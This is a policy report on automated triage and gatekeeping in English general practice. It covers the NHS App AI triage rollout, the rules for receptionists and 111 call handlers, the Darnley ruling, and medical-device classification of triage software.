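# Unsupervised AI gatekeeping in health services: triage, referral and refusal at first contact

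## What gatekeeping at first contact is, and how much of it is automated

Gatekeeping in health care means deciding whether, when and through which service a patient gets care. In England most of it happens in general practice. People register with a family doctor (a GP) at a local surgery, and must usually go through the surgery to see a hospital specialist. Receptionists have done much of this work for decades, and call handlers following scripts do it on urgent-care telephone lines. Software now does part of it too. Surgeries receive millions of requests a month through online forms, and some form systems rank the request, choose a service or offer an appointment before anyone at the surgery has read it. Whether that is acceptable depends on which decision the software makes and whether a clinician checks it before the patient acts on it.

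### One request, four decisions

An undifferentiated patient is one whose problem no clinician has yet assessed. An example is an adult who fills in a surgery's online form after two days of abdominal pain. The cause could be constipation, a urinary infection, gallstones or an appendix about to burst.

A person or software has to triage the request, which means deciding how urgently the patient needs care without making a diagnosis. The outcome is called a disposition, such as "emergency department now", "GP today", "routine appointment" or "self-care". A red flag is a symptom or fact that calls for urgent assessment whatever else the form contains, such as vomiting blood, or having fainted that morning and possibly being pregnant. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, has reported that patients use online forms for symptoms as worrying as chest pain and rectal bleeding.

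Triage errors are judged against a reference standard, the judgement or outcome that counts as correct. A system under-triages when it gives a less urgent disposition than the standard, and over-triages when it gives a more urgent one. Suppose the standard is a GP's opinion, and the GP reading the form would have wanted to see the patient the same day. Offering an appointment in ten days would be under-triage, and sending the patient straight to hospital would be over-triage. The same decision may score differently if the standard is instead whether the patient needed an operation that week. Designers also choose which kind of error to favour. NHS 111 is the National Health Service's phone and online service for urgent problems. Its systems may over-triage as a precaution when information is limited, according to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw,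 Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026), the protocol for an evaluation by the University of Oxford and the research institute RAND Europe. This puts extra demand on other services, including emergency departments.

Which service should take the request is a separate decision. When staff or software make that decision from an agreed list, without clinical judgement, it is called care navigation. For example, they might send a patient with hay fever to the pharmacy and one with a stiff back to the physiotherapist. Such a list works badly for two days of abdominal pain, because the complaint alone is not enough to determine which service the patient needs. Shaw and colleagues observe that people sometimes use "care navigation", "access triage" and "demand management" interchangeably, although triage specifically concerns urgency. This matters to buyers, because a product that "directs patients to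 the right service" might be looking up a list or judging how ill someone is.

Referral sends the patient to another service, typically in a hospital, which takes over some or all of the problem. For example, a GP who suspects appendicitis refers the patient to the surgical team. Referral normally follows an assessment, but a disposition of "emergency department now" also moves the patient out of the GP practice, without a clinician's letter.

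Last, the surgery can turn the patient away. It may do so openly, because no appointments are left or the form has closed for the day, or without anyone calling it a refusal. Telling the patient to "try a pharmacist" ends the surgery's involvement unless it comes with safety-netting, which means telling the patient which changes should make them seek help again, and how. For abdominal pain, those changes would include fever, repeated vomiting, and pain that gets worse or settles in one place.

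Different people and systems often make these decisions. The form might set the urgency, a receptionist choose the service and a GP make the referral, while patients are turned away because no appointments are left. Shaw and colleagues cite research that calls this "triage choreography", in which technology, staff and office routines together shape a decision that is rarely made at a single moment. Saying that a surgery uses AI triage therefore doesn't specify which decisions the AI makes or influences.

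### A ladder of autonomy

It leaves open, above all, how far the software goes before a person steps in. Five arrangements cover most of the ground.

| Arrangement | What the software does with the abdominal pain request | When a clinician looks |
|---|---|---|
| Collects | Asks about the pain and passes on the answers | Before anyone decides, if a clinician does the deciding |
| Suggests | Adds a proposed urgency or service for a person to accept or change | Before action, if that person is a clinician |
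| Decides, with review before action | Sets the disposition but holds it until a clinician approves | Before the patient hears anything |
| Decides, with review afterwards | Gives the patient the disposition or books the slot; a clinician checks later | After the patient has the answer |
| Decides alone | Gives the disposition or books the slot | Not as part of triage |

Software is unsupervised when its decision about a patient takes effect before any clinician has reviewed that decision. Both bottom rows meet this definition. A later check can still help the patient, but how much depends on the delay. A GP who reviews the morning's dispositions at ten o'clock can phone a patient back, whereas a monthly audit comes too late for someone with appendicitis.

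The upper rows are less secure than they look. A receptionist who accepts every suggestion adds a human to the process, but not a clinician. One product can also occupy several rows. A form that stops when someone ticks "chest pain" and displays the emergency number has made that decision alone, even if a GP reads every form that gets through. Anyone approving a system therefore has to assign each of its decisions to a row, rather than the product as a whole.

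Products on sale in England span most of this range. In a study described by the University of Oxford, a decision-support tool called Visiba Triage sends a summary of the patient's answers to a team of doctors, paramedics, pharmacists or practice nurses, who decide. A trained receptionist helps patients who cannot use the app. Rapid Health's Smart Triage, which evaluators studied in live use at Groves Medical Centre, is towards the other end of the range. NHS Innovation Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* describes patients of digital-first surgeries requesting and booking an appointment at any hour, with GPs and reception teams "freed up from triaging routine requests".

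### From the reception desk to the online form

Automated gatekeeping is older than today's AI. NHS Direct, a national telephone line, opened in 1998 with nurses taking the calls. Its successor, NHS 111, uses a scripted set of questions called NHS Pathways. The algorithms are deterministic, so the same answers always lead to the same disposition, and they work through symptoms in a largely fixed order. Shaw and colleagues describe much of the process as automated, with call handlers and clinicians involved "in some cases".

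Rwanda's national babyl service, run by the British company Babylon, delivered nearly 3.9 million AI-supported triage consultations between 2019 and 2023, according to *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026). That total shows the scale of the service, but not how many of the triage decisions were right.

In England, the pandemic led many surgeries to adopt "total triage", under which they handled every request remotely at first and saw in person only those patients they judged to need it. Most have since settled on a mixture of online, telephone and face-to-face contact. According to the blogger amcunningham72 in *Digital Triage in General Practice*, NHS England, the body that runs the service, published a recovery plan in May 2023 that put more than £240 million into a model called Modern General Practice Access.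 The model was meant to reduce the 8am rush, when patients all phone as the lines open because appointments go to whoever gets through first. Patients would instead give structured information, online or to a receptionist, and the surgery would triage it through the day. Since 1 October 2025, every practice has had to keep its online form open throughout core hours, according to Digital Health's *Online GP consultation submissions rise to 6.5m a month* (2025).

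Online requests rose steeply over those years, from 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million in October 2025, according to Alamoudi and colleagues. Part of that rise reflects more complete data. In late 2023 NHS England held data for only about three quarters of practices, and the October 2025 total included two suppliers, Rapid Health and iPlato, for the first time. But most of the rise came from more requests per practice. In September 2023 NHS England counted 2.4 million submissions at 4,757 practices, or roughly 500 each. NHS England's *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, October 2025* (2025) gives figures that work out at about 1,400 each across 5,894 practices, nearly three times as many.

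Online submissions to general practices have kept growing. NHS England's *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, July 2026* (2026) records 9.5 million for the month, even with incomplete returns from three suppliers. Of those, 6.1 million were clinical and most of the rest were administrative, such as requests for paperwork. Patients still contact practices far more often by telephone. Pulse reported 31 million calls to practices in October 2025, nearly four for every online submission that month.

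None of these totals measures automation, because a form that a GP reads in full counts the same as one resolved by software alone.

### Where things stand in late 2026

The largest plan is to add an AI triage tool to the NHS App, the health service's smartphone app. In July 2026 the government set out how it would spend £10 billion on technology over three years, and NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* gave the timetable for the tool. It is due to reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and every app user by April 2028. The tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers and can direct them to a GP appointment, a pharmacy, an emergency department, a community service or self-care advice. Patients will still be able to phone or walk in.

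The pace is quick compared with what came before. In March 2026 the health minister Zubir Ahmed said in a written answer to Parliament, *NHS* (2026), that the work was in its "early stages", with a pilot in one area and three more areas to follow by the end of the 2026/27 financial year. If the July timetable holds, release to everyone will come about nine months after the 200,000-patient stage.

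Accounts differ slightly on who makes the decisions in the NHS App's AI triage pilot. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) describes software that writes a summary to help clinicians with diagnosis and prioritisation. A clinician reviews the summary before the patient gets a call or text with the next step. The news site UKNIP likewise reported that clinicians will review all the AI's advice during the trial and can override it. These accounts place the tool among those with review before action. But NHS England describes it as either directing patients to the most appropriate service or giving clinicians the information they need to prioritise, and the first role could be performed by software acting alone. The promise of review covers the trial, and the announcement contains no equivalent for the national service. The Royal College of Nursing has asked for qualified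 professionals to keep the final decision. How much protection such a check gives, and how much delay it causes, is contested.

The case for speed rests on one pilot at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural Sussex practice with 23,000 patients on four sites. NHS England credits the tool with cutting the number of people queuing on the phone by 29%, with patient satisfaction unchanged. In LBC's *AI triage tool unveiled as part of NHS app*, the health secretary, James Murray, said the volume of calls during the 8am rush fell by about a third. These are different measures, because a queue also shortens when staff answer faster.

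*Statistics, claims and AI*, a piece in the newsletter Trust the Evidence that criticises the announcement, reproduces the press office's account of the calculation. An internal evaluation compared monthly averages from the practice's telephone system for December 2024 to April 2025 with those for the same months a year later, after the tool arrived. Comparing the same months controls for the usual winter peak, but the account includes no comparison practice. The later period also began two months after the rule on keeping online forms open took effect nationally, so some of the fall might have come with any online form. NHS England had not released the evaluation when Trust the Evidence requested it on 30 August.

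Calls can fall without demand for care falling, because a patient who used to phone about abdominal pain and now reports it in the app still needs an answer. As Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* pointed out, NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand moved from phone to online, or whether the practice's total workload fell. The 29% figure is a reasonable sign that it became easier to get through by phone, but it doesn't measure whether the tool sorted patients correctly.

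Researchers and suppliers differ on how much software already decides. Shaw and colleagues write that in AI-enabled triage "final decisions remain subject to human review" and that fully automated systems are not currently widespread in the NHS. Yet The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* reports that Smart Triage already lets over a million patients book through the app, and Health Tech World's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* gives its average triage time as three and a half minutes. If a patient can be triaged and booked at three in the morning, and staff no longer triage routine requests, the software's decision takes effect before a clinician has seen it. For someone with abdominal pain, the danger is being given an appointment that is too late, even if that appointment is with a GP.

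The two accounts are closer than they sound. A million patients is under 2% of the roughly 63 million registered with practices in the July 2026 statistics, which is compatible with "not widespread". It is harder to reconcile with the unqualified statement that humans review final decisions, unless the eventual appointment counts as the review. Alamoudi and colleagues, writing three months after the protocol, describe systems that increasingly route patients before any clinical involvement. Government statements do little to settle how much human review takes place. In another written answer, *General Practitioners*, the health minister Stephen Kinnock (2025) called online consultation tools "specifically designed to simplify administrative processes", although about two thirds of submissions in that period were clinical. He added that practices and clinicians remain responsible for identifying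 urgent cases.

It is likely that clinicians or reception staff still decide most requests in English general practice, and that software already decides a minority unsupervised. The size of that minority is unknown. RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* reports that little is known about how the NHS is using AI at first contact, and the Oxford and RAND evaluation runs until the end of January 2027. NHS England's monthly statistics record the number, type and hour of requests, but not how many of them software answered before anyone had read them.

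## Which staff may triage, refer or turn a patient away

Anyone writing a rule for triage software will compare it with the rules for receptionists and call handlers. In England, professional guidance covers reception desks at GP surgeries, a national licence covers the question system used on the 111 and 999 phone lines, and the courts have settled part of what a hospital owes a patient when a receptionist makes a mistake. Together, these rules let people without clinical training make some urgent decisions, provided that clinicians wrote the process and are available.

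### The line at the reception desk

General practice has no standard system for triage or care navigation, according to *Care navigation and triage in general practice* (2023), guidance from the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union. The BMA reserves clinical triage for clinicians, usually a nurse or GP, but says trained receptionists may do care navigation.

MDDUS is a medical defence organisation, which advises doctors and helps them when patients complain or sue. Its *How safe is your telephone triage system?* (2020) tells practices never to put non-clinical staff in a position where they exercise clinical judgement. Staff should take the patient through a defined process, using questions or algorithms agreed with the GPs, and must be able to get an immediate opinion from a clinician. They should also avoid chatting about symptoms, because a patient may take a receptionist's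 reassurance as medical advice.

When an adult reports two days of abdominal pain, a receptionist may ask the agreed questions, and may book a same-day appointment if the practice's protocol gives one to anybody with that complaint. If the patient mentions fainting, the receptionist may recognise the red flag and fetch the duty doctor. But the receptionist may not decide that it sounds like constipation and offer a later appointment, because that is a clinical judgement, even if the guess is right.

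The receptionist cannot turn the patient away either. MDDUS's *Safe telephone triage* (2023) reminds practices that they may no longer ask patients to call back another day and must deal with each contact. The receptionist can redirect the patient, for example to a pharmacy, or pass the request to a clinician, who normally makes any hospital referral.

None of this guidance is law, and it used to be less strict. MDDUS's *Telephone triage in primary care* (2013) describes a receptionist with a full appointment book who has to judge whether a worsening rash, or slightly more breathlessness than usual, needs an appointment that day. At the time, MDDUS advised practices to encourage staff to "exercise their judgement in each case" and to seek advice if they could not make a simple decision. By 2020 its advice no longer included permission to use judgement, although appointment books were still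 full.

### What receptionists do in practice

Research suggests that many receptionists routinely triage patients. Ban, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the clinically oriented roles of a general practice receptionist*, reviewed 29 UK studies published between 2000 and 2023. They found that booking can become triage when patients outnumber appointments, because receptionists often have to rank patients for the remaining slots by their own view of clinical need. In two of the studies, GPs still regarded this work as non-clinical. Three studies described training for a specific acute problem (domestic violence in two, stroke in one), but receptionists typically worked without structured support.

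Most of the 29 studies used interviews or observation. They are good evidence that receptionists triage and that many find it stressful, but they don't establish how often receptionists triage or get it wrong.

Surveys give very different figures for how often receptionists triage patients, probably because people mean different things by triage. MDDUS's 2013 article cites a poll of 1,195 GPs, nurses and practice managers in which 13% said receptionists without a medical background took part in telephone triage. Another survey from that year, cited in *Exploring the clinically orientated roles of the general practice receptionist*, put the figure at 18% of practices. In *Understanding the invisible workforce*, Litchfield, Burrows and colleagues (2022) surveyed receptionists themselves, and only 14 of the 70 respondents listed triage among the duties for which they needed medical knowledge.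 Yet 67 of the 70 rated their satisfaction with "triaging for urgent appointments", which suggests that nearly all recognised it as part of the job.

About a quarter of those receptionists (18 of 70) had training in basic triage, and nearly three quarters had training in customer service. The sample dates from 2016–17 and is small; Litchfield and colleagues had calculated that they needed 383 responses. Training may have improved since then. But total triage, introduced during the pandemic, made the receptionist's part official, and Ban and colleagues point out that practices had to adopt it without any extra training for staff.

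A receptionist following a good protocol will still get a poor result if the patient won't say what is wrong. In the studies that Ban and colleagues reviewed, patients were reluctant to describe symptoms to receptionists, and some believed that care navigation existed only to keep them away from the GP.

Some doctors and researchers conclude that reception staff should not sort patients at all. In *Formalising triage in general practice*, published in the BMJ, Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues argued that receptionists who triage informally ask questions that vary between conversations, and that nobody knows on what basis they rank patients. They wanted a member of the clinical team to triage every request, preferably through an online form. However, they cited a trial at 42 English practices in which patients had 33% more contacts over the following four weeks than under usual care when GPs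 triaged same-day requests by phone, and 48% more when nurses did. Overall costs were about the same as under usual care.

Under the written standard, only people with a clinical qualification should judge urgency, and it is hard to see why software should be exempt. Software may well be safer, though, than an untrained receptionist with three appointments left. A supplier who claims this should have measured it, because Ban and colleagues do not report how often receptionists' decisions were right.

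### How lay call handlers triage within the rules

On the 111 phone line, people without a clinical qualification triage openly, and NHS England has built the service around them. They use NHS Pathways, the scripted question system introduced earlier. It has been in use since 2005, and according to NHS Digital's *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device*, all of NHS 111 and half of England's ambulance services use it, for millions of calls a year. (NHS Digital has since merged into NHS England.)

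Only some of the staff who answer the phone may triage patients. NHS England's *Career framework competency based job descriptions* (2018) distinguishes service advisors, who answer enquiries and "do not triage patients", from health advisors, who assess callers and advise them within protocols.

NHS Digital's *How it works* describes the system in three modules. A health advisor taking a call about abdominal pain begins in Module 0, with questions about consciousness, breathing, choking and fitting. The advisor also checks whether the caller reports a known emergency, such as a heart attack or stroke, because callers who name one of these are often correct. A serious enough answer triggers an ambulance and ends the questioning.

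Otherwise the advisor moves to Module 1 and a picture of a body that matches the patient's age and sex. The advisor picks the area with the worst symptom, here the abdomen, and the system offers the question sets for it. Each answer determines the next question. The system checks for the most dangerous possibilities first, so a patient who is asked many questions generally has a less urgent problem. The call ends in a disposition, which is the kind of professional the patient needs and how soon. If the caller can't single out a main symptom, the advisor should ask a clinician for advice.

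Only clinicians can open Module 2. They use it to take over calls that have become too complex for an advisor and to check calls that advisors have already assessed.

This arrangement is consistent with the MDDUS line because the clinical judgement happens in advance. Registered doctors, nurses and paramedics write the questions, and senior clinicians from the medical royal colleges oversee the content through the *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*, which the Royal College of General Practitioners hosts. According to NHS Digital's instructions, the system itself "makes a clinical triage decision". The advisor's job is to ask the questions properly, understand the answers and enter them correctly. Clinicians who use the system, by contrast, must apply their own knowledge and not rely solely on its output.

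The NHS has accepted unsupervised triage for two decades, since an advisor can reach a disposition without a clinician joining the call.

NHS England requires a clinical check on some outcomes. Under its *Integrated urgent care key performance indicators 2025/26*, at least 80% of calls in a group that includes the less urgent ambulance dispositions (categories 3 and 4) should receive remote clinical intervention. This can catch over-triage before an ambulance sets off, but it misses callers who needed an ambulance and got self-care advice, because those calls are not in the group.

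### Training, audit and help for call handlers

Health advisors must pass assessments before they take live calls, and more before they work independently, according to NHS Digital's *Training and continuous quality improvement (CQI)* (2023). Their courses are short by clinical standards. London Ambulance Service's *111 Health Advisor roles* advertises a five-week course. Practice Plus Group (2025), a private company that runs 111 services, trains recruits for six weeks, with two written assessments followed by role-played calls. Recruits may resit once.

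*Telephone Triage Audit and Practice Development* (2025), the policy of the South East Coast ambulance trust (SECAmb), requires monthly audits of every advisor's calls. For the first six months after sign-off, an advisor should have six audits a month, five of them with the auditor listening live. The same applies to part-timers who take fewer than 200 calls a month and to staff with performance problems. Advisors who consistently perform safely should have three a month. The pass mark on the Pathways audit is 86%. An auditor who hears an imminent danger to the patient must step in and, if necessary, take over the call. Auditors also compare their marking in quarterly sessions, as a check on their own work.

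Three audited calls out of 200 is a 1.5% sample, so the scheme will miss most individual errors. It is better at finding an advisor who repeatedly makes the same mistake. Auditors mark advisors on how well they use the system, so an advisor who follows a badly written pathway perfectly will pass.

The remaining safeguard is help during the call. NHS England's *Support for NHS 111 health advisor homeworking* requires services whose advisors work from home to let them reach "more senior staff or clinicians" immediately when a call is complex or serious. Some services give advisors a virtual assistance button. As of November 2023, only advisors on the lighter audit schedule could work from home.

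NHS England has been relaxing some of these requirements, partly because services struggle to recruit. The homeworking guidance lists recent changes to the Pathways licence, including one day of mandatory training for each software update instead of two, up to twelve trainees per trainer, and more freedom for services to move staff to lighter audit. Anyone who wants software to match "the standard for call handlers" should therefore say which year's standard they mean.

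### When a receptionist's mistake injures a patient

The leading case on receptionists is *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust*, a hospital case in which Lloyd-Jones (2018) gave the unanimous judgment of the UK Supreme Court.

Michael Darnley was 26 when someone hit him on the head in south London in May 2010. A friend drove him to the emergency department at Mayday Hospital in Croydon, where staff recorded his arrival at 8.26pm. He told the receptionist that he felt very unwell and thought he had a head injury. She told him he would have to wait up to four or five hours. When he said he felt as if he was about to collapse, she replied that staff would treat him as an emergency if he did. But a triage nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes, as was standard for head injuries. He left after 19 minutes without telling anyone, and collapsed at his mother's house at about 9.30pm.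 Surgeons operated at 1am to remove a large blood clot pressing on his brain, but he suffered severe paralysis on his left side. The trial judge found that if he had collapsed in the hospital, he would have had the operation sooner and made a nearly full recovery.

Darnley lost at trial and, by a majority, in the Court of Appeal. Lord Justice Jackson thought that a duty to give accurate waiting times would create a new kind of liability for the NHS, and that hospitals might respond by telling receptionists to say nothing. Lord Justice Sales thought the law should not require a busy department to give perfectly accurate waiting times. Both thought Darnley was responsible for his own decision to leave.

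The Supreme Court disagreed on each point. Hospitals have long owed a duty of care to people who come to an emergency department, and Darnley was owed it once he had given his details and been booked in. That duty includes taking reasonable care not to give misleading information that could foreseeably cause physical injury. The trust owes it whether a doctor or a receptionist gives the information. The duty does not require waiting times accurate to the minute, and pressure on staff could still count in the hospital's favour when a court decides whether they were careless. It was also foreseeable that a patient who expected to wait five hours might go home.

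The level of care a court expects depends on the job. Lloyd-Jones held the receptionists to the standard of "an averagely competent and well-informed person" working as an emergency department receptionist. Such a person should know and be able to explain how the department normally handles a head injury, but can't be expected to give medical advice. Both receptionists on duty that evening knew the procedure, and no one could explain why Darnley hadn't been told.

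The trust lost because of what the receptionist said about waiting. The case doesn't establish that a receptionist must recognise a brain injury. The trial judge rejected Darnley's separate complaint that reception staff should have given him priority, because his condition had not looked serious enough to alert them.

The duty probably extends beyond hospital reception, though. The Court of Appeal had already held an ambulance service liable in *Kent v Griffiths* (2001), partly because a call handler gave misleading assurances that an ambulance was on its way. Lloyd-Jones also accepted that a hospital could explain the wait through a leaflet or a notice. If a notice can meet the duty, a misleading notice can presumably breach it, and so can a misleading message on a surgery's online form. How liability is shared when software produced the message is a separate question.

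### Why physician assistants may not see new patients

Physician associates, now called physician assistants, have much shorter clinical training than doctors. After a dispute over their safety, *The Leng review* (Leng, 2025) recommended that they not see undifferentiated patients "except within clearly defined national clinical protocols". The exception covers adults whom someone else has already triaged as having minor ailments. Leng argued that an unusual disease is most likely to be missed when a patient first turns up with new symptoms, and that a wrong first diagnosis can put the patient on the wrong course, with catastrophic results.

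Leng found no compelling evidence in primary care research that physician assistants were safe or that they were unsafe, and relied partly on the views of patients and clinicians. A regulator considering triage software is likely to face the same difficulty, and Leng dealt with it by restricting the role without waiting for better studies.

NHS England (2025) told employers that physician assistants must not see undifferentiated patients and must "not triage patients". Leng's Recommendation 4, which covers undifferentiated patients, had not mentioned triage. In July 2026 the High Court refused the physician assistants' union permission for a judicial review on every ground (Pulse, *High Court dismisses PA union's legal challenge over Leng recommendations*). In response, the BMA called on the government to go further and ban physician assistants from seeing undifferentiated patients.

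It looks odd that a physician assistant, who has a clinical education, may not triage, while a 111 health advisor with six weeks' training may. Leng's reasoning explains much of the difference. Leng was worried about people diagnosing and choosing the first treatment on their own judgement, which health advisors don't do. Leng would also have let physician assistants work at first contact within a national protocol, which is roughly how health advisors work. NHS England's flat ban on triage by physician assistants is harder to reconcile with the rules for 111.

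### The United States and the Netherlands

American law puts more weight on who may send a patient away from an emergency department. The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986 (EMTALA) applies to hospitals that take part in Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. These hospitals must give anyone who comes to the emergency department and asks for care a medical screening examination to establish whether they have an emergency condition. The federal regulation, 42 CFR 489.24, requires the examiner to be someone the hospital's bylaws or rules designate as qualified, who need not be a doctor. Under federal guidance for inspectors, triage does not count as this examination, so a hospital cannot send a patient home merely because a nurse ranked them as low priority.

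Telephone triage in the United States relies largely on licensed nurses, though the detailed rules vary by state. National guidelines from the American Nurses Association and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing bar nurses from delegating nursing judgement to unlicensed staff. On that principle, an unlicensed person may record a caller's symptoms for a nurse, but the nurse decides how urgent they are.

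Dutch triage is closer to English reception work but has more formal recognition. Practice assistants, who work in the surgery alongside the GP, do most of the telephone triage in practices that have it. Rodrigues and colleagues cite research that found the process efficient but called for better training. In focus groups described in *Improving personal continuity in general practice*, some Dutch GPs thought triage had become too complex for assistants without extra training. Others doubted that even advanced training would be enough, and one called triage "one of the most difficult parts of our profession". An assistant had heard of a practice so short of staff that it had stopped triaging and booked appointments back to back.

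### Which role an automated assistant resembles

The English roles compare as follows.

| Role | Decisions allowed | Training | Supervision | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP receptionist | Book, redirect from an agreed list, pass red flags to a clinician | Varies by practice | A clinician should be available at once | The practice |
| Emergency department receptionist | Book patients in and explain the usual wait | Set by the hospital | A triage nurse sees the patient next | The NHS trust, under *Darnley* |
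| 111 service advisor | Answer enquiries, but not triage | Competency-based, over the first year | Senior staff in the call centre | The 111 provider |
| 111 health advisor | Give the disposition that NHS Pathways reaches | Five or six weeks, with assessments | Monthly call audits and immediate help | The 111 provider, with NHS England responsible for the questions |
| Physician assistant | No triage; Leng would allow minor ailments in adults, within protocols | Clinical, but much shorter than a doctor's | A named doctor | The employer, and the assistant personally to the regulator |
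| GP or triage nurse | Triage on their own judgement; GPs also refer | Professional qualification and registration | Professional regulation and local review | The practice or employer, and the clinician personally to the regulator |

Software that looks up "hay fever" and returns "pharmacy" is doing the receptionist's job, and a clinician needs to approve its list just as they would the receptionist's. Software that takes a patient through fixed questions to a disposition is closer to the health advisor. The NHS already runs a version without an advisor. On 111 online, patients aged five and over, or someone acting for them, answer questions from the same algorithm as the phone line, according to the NHS. No advisor is there to notice that the patient is struggling to breathe or has misunderstood a question, or to call for a clinician. There are also no calls to audit for how well an advisor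 listened.

An assistant that works out urgency itself from whatever the patient types belongs nearer the bottom of the table. If no clinician wrote down in advance which answers lead to which disposition, the software is exercising something like clinical judgement, and no English rule lets an unqualified person do that. NHS England says the new NHS App tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers, but NHS Pathways does that too, so the description doesn't establish whether the tool follows rules clinicians set in advance or works out urgency itself.

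## What the law requires of triage software

No statute in England requires a clinician to check each triage decision before the patient acts on it. The limits on unsupervised software come mainly from general laws on medical devices and personal data, and from two NHS safety standards. Suppliers who sell abroad must also comply with the European Union's AI Act, or with American federal and state rules. A product can meet one of these sets of requirements and break another, so a buyer has to check each one.

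### Whether the software is a medical device

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software that its manufacturer intends for purposes such as the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring or treatment of disease. The intended purpose is the use the manufacturer describes in the labelling, instructions and promotional material, so the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), starts from those. The MHRA does not accept a disclaimer such as "this is not a medical device" when the marketing makes a medical claim, such as a promise to spot urgent cases.

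Suppose the patient with two days of abdominal pain phones a surgery and an AI receptionist answers. If it only takes a name, number and message, and queues the message in order of arrival, it is working as an answering machine and is probably not a medical device. If it detects the word "fainted" and moves the message to the top of the queue, or tells the caller to go to hospital, it is assessing how serious the illness might be. That is much closer to a medical purpose, even if the voice and script are identical.

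NHS England's *AI in General Practice* (2025), a survey of companies selling AI to surgeries in South East England, puts the line in roughly the same place. It assumes that a chatbot which only signposts patients or handles administration is not a device, and that a tool which determines urgency is. It can be hard to tell from outside which kind a product is. For example, InTouchNow's AI voice receptionist was live at 17 practices in mid-2025, and the survey lists it under triage and routing. The supplier said its class I assurance (the lowest device class) was "in progress". A manufacturer must finish that work before it supplies a device, but a product that only takes messages needs no device registration. The entry doesn't describe what the receptionist does with an urgent call, which a buyer would need to know to judge whether it is a device.

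Software that summarises is harder to classify. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that, under recent MHRA guidance on voice tools, software is not a device under the current rules if it is intended solely to transcribe or summarise clinical conversations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A year earlier, NHS England had told surgeries that every summarising tool had to be registered as at least a class I device. The new guidance concerns tools that listen to consultations, but a supplier of an AI receptionist could make the same argument about a summary of a phone call. If that argument succeeded, the law would place few requirements on a summary that left out the fainting, even though a GP who relied on it might offer the wrong appointment.

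### Which risk class it belongs to

Devices fall into class I, IIa, IIb or III, in rising order of risk. For most class I devices, including software, the manufacturer assesses its own product, declares that it meets the requirements and registers it with the MHRA. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation, called an approved body in Britain and a notified body in the EU, must first examine the manufacturer's evidence. A triage tool therefore needs an outside check before patients use it only if it is in class IIa or above.

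Britain and the EU draw that boundary differently. The British rules still follow a 1993 European directive. The EU has replaced it with Regulation 2017/745, whose Rule 11 deals specifically with software.

| | Great Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for triage software | Does it allow "direct diagnosis"? | Does it provide information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment? |
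| Likely class | I, if it ranks urgency without diagnosing | IIa at least |
| When the class rises | If it diagnoses, or supplies the decisive information for a diagnosis | IIb if a decision could cause serious deterioration or surgery; III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration |
| Outside examination before sale | None in class I | A notified body examines the evidence |

A literal reading of Rule 11 could put almost any triage tool in class III, since a wrong answer about chest pain can kill, but official EU guidance on the rule is more moderate. It classifies software by how serious the patient's condition is and by whether the software makes a diagnosis or "drives clinical management", which includes triage. A triage tool for people who may be critically ill would therefore be class IIb, and one limited to less serious complaints would be class IIa. Anyone can use a general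 practice form, so a supplier would struggle to show that critically ill patients never do.

The same software might therefore be class I in London and class IIa or IIb in Dublin. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules, so the classification can also differ within the United Kingdom. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the Regulation that would rewrite Rule 11, which may narrow the gap.

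British practice is also less settled than the table suggests. NHS England's survey lists automated triage tools as likely class IIa because they determine the urgency and direction of care. This classification is an assumption made in the survey, and it is hard to reconcile with the registration of NHS Pathways as a class I device. A buyer who sees "class I" on a triage product can conclude that the supplier assessed its own compliance, but not that it broke the law.

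### What changes when the human goes

PATCHS is an online form system made by Spectra Analytics. About 1,000 English practices were using it in early 2024, and roughly 200 of them had switched on its AI Triage feature. Brown, Peek and Kontopantelis (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Online Consultations*, describe the feature as a class I device, registered since October 2021. (Brown was the company's part-time chief medical officer and a shareholder.) They justify the class by saying that the software offers triage and signposting without "direct diagnosis". Its intended purpose is to help patients and practice staff make triage decisions, "not to replace human judgment".

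The software uses the patient's typed message, age and sex, and the type of request, to predict whether the request is an emergency, urgent or routine. It adds a red or orange flag to emergency and urgent requests and moves them to the top of the inbox. Staff see the prediction already filled in and can change it.

If a surgery connected the routine forms to the appointment book without anyone reading them, the software's label would determine when the patient is seen, and the surgery would be using the product outside its intended purpose. To support that use, Spectra Analytics would have to rewrite the intended purpose and produce a clinical evaluation of the software acting alone. Evidence that staff and software together catch most urgent cases would no longer be enough, because staff would not be reading the routine forms.

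The British risk class, however, might not change. The test is whether the software allows direct diagnosis, and it can book a patient with abdominal pain for next week without diagnosing anything. This looks like the largest gap in the current rules, because a product can move from advising staff to deciding alone, which greatly changes the danger to patients, without any outside body having to examine it. Under Rule 11, the product would already need a notified body while staff were still reading the forms. Removing the staff would strengthen the case for class IIb, since nobody would be left to catch a mistake before it caused harm.

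PATCHS already responds to some requests before staff are involved. According to Brown and colleagues, a patient whose request looks like an emergency immediately gets a message advising them to contact the emergency services. If the request looks urgent and the surgery is closed, the message directs them to NHS 111. A patient whose request looks routine may see self-help advice from the NHS website. If they accept the advice and cancel the request, the form goes to a separate folder of cancelled requests instead of the inbox, and staff can choose whether to open it.

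That last route is the risky one because, if the software mistook early appendicitis for something routine and the patient took the advice, possibly no one at the surgery would ever read the form. The supplier can fairly reply that the patient made the decision and could have ignored the advice, and that the stated purpose is to assist patients as well as staff. But the software is then leaving the decision to the judgement of a patient who came to the surgery because they didn't know how serious the pain was. A buyer should ask whether the intended purpose refers to the judgement of staff or of the patient.

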